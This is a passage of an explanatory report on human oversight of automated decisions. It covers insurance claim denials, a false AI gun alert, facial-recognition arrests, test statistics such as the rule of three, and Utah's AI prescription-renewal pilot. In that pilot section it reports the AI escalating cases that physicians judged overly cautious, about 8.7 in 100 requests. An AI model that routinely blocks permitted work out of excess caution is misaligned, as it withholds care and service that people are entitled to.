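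The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards beyond extra reviewers for automated government decisions, including a clear way to challenge them, a plain explanation of how the process works, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also proposed a body with power to audit automated decisions, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle.

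### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna used a program called PxDx to find claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses the company accepted for it. A Cigna doctor then had to sign off the denial. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and the system let them sign off without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

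*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's, reports that a former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50, in about ten seconds per batch. That is too little time to read the claims, so the doctor could not have judged them individually.

Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months would take 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and 15,000 hours at three minutes each. If a doctor can review carefully for five hours a day and works 40 days in two months, Cigna would have needed 75 doctors doing only this work to spend three minutes on each claim. At that pace, the director who denied 60,000 claims in a month would have needed 3,000 hours, but a month has fewer than 750. Even diligent doctors could not have given these claims a real medical review unless there were more doctors or fewer claims.

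Cigna defended PxDx as a standard review similar to those that other insurers use, according to *Cigna sued over algorithm allegedly used to deny claims*. Software can be good at comparing a treatment code with a list of diagnoses, and if the list is right, a doctor may add little. The speed of the reviews does not show how many denials were wrong. But if the company's defense rests on the software's accuracy, it needs better evidence than a doctor's approval after 1.2 seconds. Checking a random sample of 1,000 denials at three minutes each would take 50 hours and give a reasonable estimate of the error rate.

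Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate because so few patients make them. PBS cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals. If 5% of those denials were wrong, even 600 successful appeals would correct only 4% of the 15,000 errors. A company that assumed every denial without an appeal was correct would count at least 99.8% of its denials as correct.

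These were requests for payment, so the immediate effect of an error was an unexpected bill. An insurer can reverse a mistaken bill more easily than a missed treatment, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each case. The complaint gives the same 1.2-second average that ProPublica had published, so it should not count as a second source for that figure.

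### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a student even though the reviewers of an AI gun-detection system had followed their procedure. The county's schools use the system, Omnilert, to scan images from about 7,000 security cameras for guns. According to the East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nothing more should happen.

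Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert raised an alert. The Baltimore Banner published the school system's timeline of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
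| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

School staff also received the original alert, for their information. The principal did not know that the reviewers had cancelled it, a school spokesperson told Campus Safety (*Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*). The alert could therefore reach the police without going through the reviewers. They had caught the error within two minutes, but the principal acted on the alert eleven minutes later.

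The police then received less information than the reviewers had. According to CNN, police told a local television station that they had responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The officers would probably have approached Allen differently if they had known that a camera system had raised the alert and that trained staff had rejected it. Allen remembered seeing about eight police cars and wondering, with a gun pointed at him, whether he was about to die. The officers searched him and found no weapon.

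Omnilert attributed the false alert to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The state's Inspector General for Education instead blamed the movement of Allen's hand, found no sign of bias and called for more training, in a report that The Baltimore Banner covered the following month. Government Technology reported that the superintendent of schools defended the use of the system. The school system also said it would remind staff of the procedure during annual safety training.

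Training may help, but it relies on a frightened employee remembering a rule while responding to a possible gun. Changing who receives each message would be more dependable. The system could withhold the alert from school staff until a reviewer validates it. That would have prevented this incident, but it would delay warnings by a minute or two, and people could die in that time if the gun were real. There is therefore a good case for warning the school at once. But then the cancellation needs to reach everyone who received the warning, and somebody needs to confirm that they have seen it. The school's police officer could also check with the reviewers before calling the precinct.

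The Kenwood reviewers would do well on most measures of performance, because they looked at the image and quickly made the right decision. But the system as a whole did not stop the error, because the police still acted on it.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police use facial recognition to search a database of photographs for the people who look most like a suspect. Many American departments call a match an investigative lead, so officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. Detroit had a rule of this kind when its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and a search using a still from the security video had returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph. The document reporting the match included a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

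A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams. Officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him overnight. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up added little new evidence. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then confirmed the resemblance. Suppose a program wrongly matches one face in a million. A search of ten million photographs would return about ten innocent people who look like the thief, even if the thief is not in the database. Asking someone to compare one of those ten with the same video is a poor test, because the program has already selected them for their resemblance to the thief. Williams's phone records, or a witness who could place him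 elsewhere, would have given the detective information that the software did not have.

An eyewitness is a better check than a contractor working from a video, but can also confirm a wrong match. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search returned her photograph and the victim picked it from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and officers could have checked that against the video and the victim's description before they went to her home. Prosecutors dropped that case too.

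Known wrongful arrests alone do not give an error rate for facial recognition. Calculating one would require the number of searches, the number of arrests that followed, and the share of those arrests that were wrong, including cases in which innocent people never managed to prove their innocence.

Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and changed its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must have independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The old rule covered how much weight officers should give a match. A supervisor can check compliance with the new rule much more easily, by looking for the evidence in the file.

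### Matching the remedy to the failure

These cases involve four different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| What was missing | Where | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer | MiDAS's automatic findings and most Robodebt debts | An employee who investigates before the agency demands money |
| Time | Cigna | More doctors, or fewer claims for each doctor |
| Independent information | Michigan's staff-handled cases and Detroit's line-ups | Weekly wages, or evidence from outside the video |
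| A correction that reached the person acting | Kenwood | A cancellation sent to everyone who received the alert |

Doubling the number of investigators in Michigan would not have corrected the averaged wages they were given. Cigna's doctors may have had access to everything they needed in the patient's file, but they were working too fast to open it. At Kenwood, more reviewers would have cancelled the same alert, and the principal still would not have known it was cancelled.

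Testing reviewers with planted errors would expose some of these failures. A doctor who denies 50 claims in ten seconds will also deny a planted claim that Cigna should pay. A Michigan investigator would probably have approved a planted case in which averaging wages created the discrepancy, but the tester would have caught the mistake only by knowing the claimant's real weekly wages. If the tester had relied on the agency's own records, the investigator would have passed.

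The same test would have missed the problem at Kenwood if it had stopped when the reviewers pressed "cancel". To find out whether anyone still acted on a false alert after it was cancelled, the school system would have needed a drill that followed the alert to the principal and the police officer, with the precinct warned in advance.

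## How much testing justifies removing the reviewer?

Before an organisation lets a model act without prior review, it needs evidence that the model makes few enough errors on its own. This evidence usually comes from a trial in which people check every output and count the mistakes. A trial with no mistakes is reassuring, but if it covered only a few hundred cases, it is weaker evidence than it may seem.

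### The rule of three

Suppose a model's true error rate is e, and an error in one case makes an error in another no more likely. The chance of getting n cases right in a row is then (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gets 100 cases right about 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 hardly counts against a 1% error rate. Statisticians usually look for the error rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

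(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so:

e ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. It gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n clean cases:

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

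The limit is the highest error rate that is still plausible after the test. The true rate may be far below it, since a perfect model would also have made no errors.

With strong review and reversal, the company in the earlier example could accept an error rate of 1%, which takes about 300 error-free cases to show. With neither safeguard, it could accept only 0.01%, which takes about 30,000. A 300-case trial would therefore be a hundredth of the size needed to justify removing both safeguards.

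A single error raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the company would need about 47,000 cases to show an error rate of no more than 0.01%. It should decide before the trial how many errors it will allow. If it restarts the count after every error, even a bad model will eventually pass. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases with no errors. A strict test can also fail good models. A model with an error rate of 0.001%, ten times better than the company needs, would make at least one error in 30,000 cases about a quarter of the time.

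Conformal risk control needs only 9,999 clean cases for the same 0.01% target. It needs fewer because it limits the average risk over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, and does not give 95% confidence about the set the company actually drew.

### Why a clean run can mislead

The rule of three applies to one fixed model and one stable stream of cases. An updated model may be better or worse than the one before it. If a company reviews 1,000 cases a month and updates its model every month, it never has more than 1,000 cases of direct evidence about the version in use. Three years of error-free results would still justify some optimism about the next version. The company can also run each new version on a stored set of old cases, but these go out of date, and developers may have tuned the model to them.

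The users can change too. People who volunteer for a trial may be healthier, more careful or more comfortable with computers than later users. Some users also adapt to the model, as thieves do when they learn which payments a fraud model allows.

A more awkward problem is that somebody has to decide which outputs were wrong. If reviewers notice only a share k of the errors, a trial in which they notice none has an upper limit of:

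3 ÷ (n × k)

The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. If reviewers in a 250-case trial did no better and found no errors, the result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3.6%, three times the limit that assumes they catch every error. An organisation that uses reviewers' findings to decide whether it still needs review will therefore get the most reassuring results from its least attentive reviewers. Planting errors in the trial helps because the share that reviewers catch provides an estimate of k.

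Cases may also not be independent. A thousand renewals from 100 patients with ten prescriptions each provide less information than one renewal from each of a thousand patients, because a mistake in one patient's medical history can affect all ten of their renewals.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers aircraft software and similar systems, where the acceptable failure rate can be around one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

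Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates would not save much testing. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, but they said that programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and that showing these shared failures to be rare enough would take about as much testing as before.

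Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a view about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If that person has no strong view at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a chance of about t ÷ (t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. The chance that it will last as long again is therefore about 50%, however long it has run. Similarly, after 250 cases without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next 250 is about half, and the chance of none in the next 10,000 is about 2%.

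Evidence from before testing, such as a mathematical proof or the developer's record on similar products, can justify more confidence than this. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such evidence but doubted that it could support claims far beyond what testing had shown.

Few uses of AI need a failure rate of one in a billion. A payments company can collect 30,000 test cases in a day, although finding out which were fraudulent takes longer. Testing is least adequate where errors are severe and cases accumulate slowly, which is also where people have the most reason to want a reviewer.

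### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for driverless cars was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that the rate was 20% lower than for human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

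Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company's analysis of those miles, which ran to June, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That many miles is more than enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, and the reported reduction is about four times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

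The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts here because the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death in 270 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo's cars may well prevent deaths, as the injury figures suggest, but they haven't driven enough miles to show it directly.

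The analysis is also Waymo's own, and it combines miles driven by successive versions of the software. A good record on one kind of road may not carry over to another. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several of them entered an area closed for construction, but they continued to operate on city streets.

Waymo had to remove the driver to collect these 270 million miles, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while it gathered the evidence. An organisation can reduce that risk by removing the reviewer in stages, so that an undiscovered fault affects fewer people.

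### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying this with prescription renewals, which an AI system run by Doctronic, a health technology company, has handled since January 2026. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

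A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy data, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Human review of its renewals loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review under the agreement | Upper limit if reviewers find no errors |
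|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | A physician reviews every renewal afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | All later patients | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume |

The limits in the table count each patient as one case and assume that physicians notice every error.

Moving from prior review to full retrospective review and then to sampling is a sensible order. But 250 patients spread evenly over 190 drugs would give fewer than two per drug. After phase two there would be six or seven, and six cases without an error give an upper limit of about 39% on the error rate for that drug (using the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases). Common drugs will have many more cases and rare ones perhaps none. Some of the system's skill presumably carries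 over from one drug to another, but a fault in how it handles one rare drug could go undetected in both phases.

Sampling in phase three adds evidence slowly. If the system handled 2,000 renewals a month and physicians reviewed 10% of them, reviewing 30,000 cases would take more than twelve years. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

### Did Utah set a pass mark?

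The agreement sets no numerical threshold for moving from one phase to the next. It lists measures without target values, including the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its recommendations that physicians agree with (the concordance rate), and later how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The state's later letter to its medical board requires "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, but also gives no figure.

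Utah did publish pass marks for a similar pilot, in which an AI system from another company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires that physicians' agreement with the system exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which they review before the renewal is issued, and 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion could therefore pass with up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With nine disagreements in 1,000, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 1.6%.

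Without a numeric limit on disagreements, officials and the company can look at the test results first and then decide that they are good enough. One argument against a limit is that a simple percentage counts all disagreements equally, though one dangerous renewal matters more than ten disagreements about whether a blood test is recent enough. A regulator can deal with this by setting separate limits for serious and minor disagreements.

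### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

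The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% of these and overly cautious in 31%. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 65.5 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 4.3 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 2.2 |
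| AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 19.3 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it overly cautious | 8.7 |

Unnecessary escalations were thus about four times as common as renewals that neither physician accepted. This imbalance is probably the right one, since an unnecessary escalation usually takes some of a physician's time, while a wrong renewal can harm a patient. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The office expects that reducing overcaution would eventually improve access to care, but says it is in no hurry to do so.

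Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more medications. That would probably increase both correct and wrong renewals, and the results from the more cautious version would no longer apply to the system in use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned that after a customer accepts an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny.

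The 97% acceptance rate is less impressive than it looks because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first physician had questioned, so their review could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the accepted renewals and questioned 5% of them, only about 86% of the AI's recommendations would have satisfied both physicians. The sample was also small. If 97% was the result for 250 recommendations, the true share that neither physician would accept could plausibly be between 5% and 6%.

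### Why agreement is not correctness

The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask an important question, or the patient gave a wrong answer, the physician could approve the AI's mistake. Michigan's investigators were in a similar position when they checked fraud findings against averaged wages.

The pharmacy data leave out much of what a physician might want to know. The state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists laboratory results, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge summaries and new diagnoses among the gaps. For example, a patient who takes metformin for diabetes may not know that their kidneys have begun to fail, so the AI and the reviewing physician may both see no reason to stop the drug. If both approve the renewal, the pilot records an agreement.

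The AI is not always wrong when a physician disagrees with it. The second physician usually thought the first one's request for more information was unnecessary. The State of Utah's presentation *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that physicians find the AI's recommendations about as acceptable as a colleague's. Matching the rate of agreement between physicians is a fair standard for routine decisions on which competent physicians differ, but two physicians can agree on a wrong answer, especially if both start from the same AI-written history.

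The physicians also worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare, so they may have had a reason to be lenient. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may follow it, as many did in the experiments described earlier. In a better test, independent physicians would have the patient's full records and decide before seeing the AI's answer. Testers could also plant cases with a known reason to refuse, such as a recent test showing kidney failure.

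The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board that the rate at which the AI agrees with physicians is not enough to establish that it is safe to use independently. The College wants evaluators to measure whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or does worse for historically underserved groups. Measuring most of these requires following patients after the renewal, because a physician's agreement at the time doesn't show how the medicine later affected them.

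About three months after launch, the state reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the cases in which the AI and physicians disagreed carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Physicians approved every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Even if none of the 250 phase-one patients suffered serious harm, the rule of three would allow a serious-harm rate of up to 1.2%.

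### Should Utah have suspended the pilot?

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a physician checks for side effects and new drug interactions, adjusts the dose, and considers whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

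The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

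The state's reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, provided the physicians review carefully, but it does not establish whether the AI will be safe when they stop. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported suspension, warned that pressure to work quickly could lead the physicians to rubber-stamp the AI's outputs. Review in phase one would then be nominal, and the pilot would collect misleadingly high agreement rates to justify phase two.

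Conventional renewals are not always careful either. The AI office's memorandum describes clinicians working through queues of requests with little individual review, and notes that most states let pharmacists supply some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Requiring full medical records would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services meet. Delay also harms patients, since some stop taking medicines they need when they can't get a renewal. But the office conceded that the comparison with conventional services is incomplete, because a patient's history matters most in chronic illness and an AI chat lacks a pharmacist's face-to-face contact with patients.

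The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and recording why any patient refuses both. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and having the system ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These changes address specific gaps in the information the AI has. Suspending the pilot would not have fixed those gaps by itself, although the state could have made the changes during a suspension.

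### Where the pilot stood in October 2026

Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. On 12 October, Yesil (2026) still described the reduction in human oversight as a plan in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, so phase two had probably not begun. The original 12-month term ended later that month, and the pilot could continue only if the state extended or amended the agreement.

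A summary of Mello's March 2026 article, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), reports that no independent review was planned at the time. The state has since started a third-party evaluation, which is to include checking the data Doctronic reported. Yesil's October account still relied on the original agreement rates and cited no findings from the evaluation.

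Accounts of the phases also differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. If physicians checked only 100 of 1,000 renewals and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while the agreement applies it to the first 250 patients overall. The agreement's drug list has about nine classes, so review by class would cover about 2,250 renewals and give much better evidence about the less common medicines. These accounts may reflect amendments, which the state can make in writing, or they may be mistaken.

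ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has widened its use of AI prescribing with three new pilots, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's renewal results are of limited use for judging the acne pilot. In a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. A first prescription has neither safeguard, so the acne system needs its own evidence.

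## How do safety standards and medical regulators match evidence to automation?

Utah's officials wrote their own test plan for prescription renewals, but engineers who build weapons, cars and medical devices can usually start from a published scheme that sorts uses of software into risk tiers, each with its own required tests, controls or approvals. In most schemes, the tier depends on how much harm an error could do and how directly the software controls what happens next. The schemes differ widely in how much a developer can reduce the requirements by putting a person between the software's output and the resulting action.

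### The US military standard

MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), is the US Department of Defense's standard for finding and reducing hazards in its equipment. Engineers who use it normally rate a hazard by how severe an accident could be and how likely it is. *System Safety* states that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data, so engineers rate software by severity and by how much control it has over the hardware.

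*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) breaks the procedure into four steps. Engineers first identify a hazard and classify its severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, hospitalize at least three people or cause a loss of at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible if it would do less harm than that. The categories also cover environmental damage.

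The engineers then decide how much control the software has:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility that a person or another system will detect a fault and intervene safely |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
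| 3 | Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard |
| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information |

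Next, they combine the two ratings in a matrix to get a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the amount of analysis and testing that the standard requires:

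| Index | Required work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 4 | Safety testing |
| 5 | None |

Finally, the engineers check that the work is complete and use the results to reassess the hazard. If the work for index 1 is missing or unfinished, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high; for index 2 it is serious, for index 3 medium and for index 4 low. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

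### One model in three categories

Suppose an army develops a model that spots people in the camera images from a driverless supply truck. The model and its error rate are the same in all three of these uses:

| Use | Category | Index if an error could kill | Index if the worst result is a permanent partial disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model applies the brakes, and nobody and nothing else can do so in time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
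| The model displays a warning to a remote driver, who must brake at once | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Planners use the model's daily counts of pedestrians to choose quieter routes | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When an error could kill someone, having a remote driver does not change the index, so the developers have to do the same analysis and testing as if the model worked the brakes itself. For the less severe accident, having a driver means only that they don't have to analyze the code.

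This is strict, but it makes sense for an urgent warning, because the driver mostly carries out the model's instruction. If the model misses a pedestrian, the driver doesn't know to brake, and if it warns late, the driver has no time to check the warning.

Requiring approval before each action doesn't automatically earn much credit either. A category 3 system needs redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard, as well as a person or another system to complete the command. If the truck moved off only after a driver confirmed that the road was clear, it would not qualify if the driver could see only the model's display. It might qualify if it also had a separate laser scanner and other independent sensors. Michigan's investigators also lacked independence because they relied on the computer's averaged wages.

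The standard also ranks ways of reducing a hazard. The best is to eliminate it through design, followed by changing the design to make accidents rarer or less severe, adding engineered safety features, and adding warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and developers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. The Baltimore County schools' plan to remind staff of the gun-alert procedure during annual training falls in this last group.

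### How well does the standard work for AI?

Even for ordinary software, programmes don't always do the required work. Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, told an industry conference that programmes often stopped their analysis once they had assigned an index. They then labelled some requirements as safety-related and tested those, which at best provides the evidence for index 3. For software at index 1 or 2, that leaves a high or serious risk of unknown size, which somebody must formally accept.

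Buyers and developers can also tailor the list of tasks if both sides approve, according to a guide to applying the standard, Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). This is sensible for unusual equipment, but both sides may also agree to changes because they want to finish quickly.

The software rules in MIL-STD-882E date from 2012. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes the only change to the standard since then, which took effect in September 2023 and added provisions on harm to civilians. Hales lists no changes to the software rules. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version as the most current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and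 that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the Department of Defense's standardisation council approved it.

AI is one of the gaps. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from a US Army safety office, describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI. The planned topics for 882F include AI, and Mutuel's office has begun revising its own rules, including how engineers determine how much control the software has. The office expects to certify systems up to the level at which AI makes decisions that a person can override, but not systems whose decisions nobody can override.

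The main difficulty is that engineers learn much less from analysing the design and code of a trained model than from analysing those of conventional software. An engineer can find the line in a conventional program that determines when to brake, but in a neural network that decision depends on millions of numbers learned from data, and the surrounding code may be short and faultless. Analysis of design and code separates indexes 1 and 2 from index 3, so the extra work required for the most dangerous uses suits AI least.

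Engineers can replace it with work on the data and the training process. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022), a US Navy presentation, sets out 14 level-of-rigour tasks for AI across five stages. For the truck, a useful task would be to check whether the training images include people lying down, carrying large loads or standing in heavy rain.

### Cars: can the driver avoid the harm?

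ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, gives more weight to drivers' ability to avoid harm than MIL-STD-882E gives to operators' ability. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injury, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and "controllability", which is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. They rate a hazard "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% can, and "difficult to control" if fewer can.

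These ratings lead to either a safety level from A to D (the strictest) or no special requirements. A potentially fatal fault in an everyday driving situation gets level D if it is difficult to control, C if it is normally controllable and B if it is simply controllable. A capable driver can therefore lower the requirements by two levels, whereas the remote driver of the supply truck made no difference.

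Controllability is close to a catch rate, and a manufacturer can measure it by triggering the fault while drivers are in a simulator or on a test track. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can claim the 90% rating if all 20 drivers in a test avoid the harm. By the formula behind the rule of three, 20 successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers would succeed. It would take 29 successes without a failure to show 90%, and about 300 to show 99%. Drivers in a test may also be more alert than people driving home from work.

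A driverless car would usually get the worst controllability rating, although pedestrians and other drivers can sometimes get out of the way.

For software, ISO 26262 mainly prescribes methods. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts 75 software development techniques in the standard, each highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the safety level. It finds that these techniques clearly favour conventional programming languages, so car makers face much the same problem with AI as the military does.

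*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds no direct alignment between the levels in ISO 26262 and those in MIL-STD-882E, so a supplier cannot directly convert a car part's safety level into a military index.

### Industrial plants: a target failure rate

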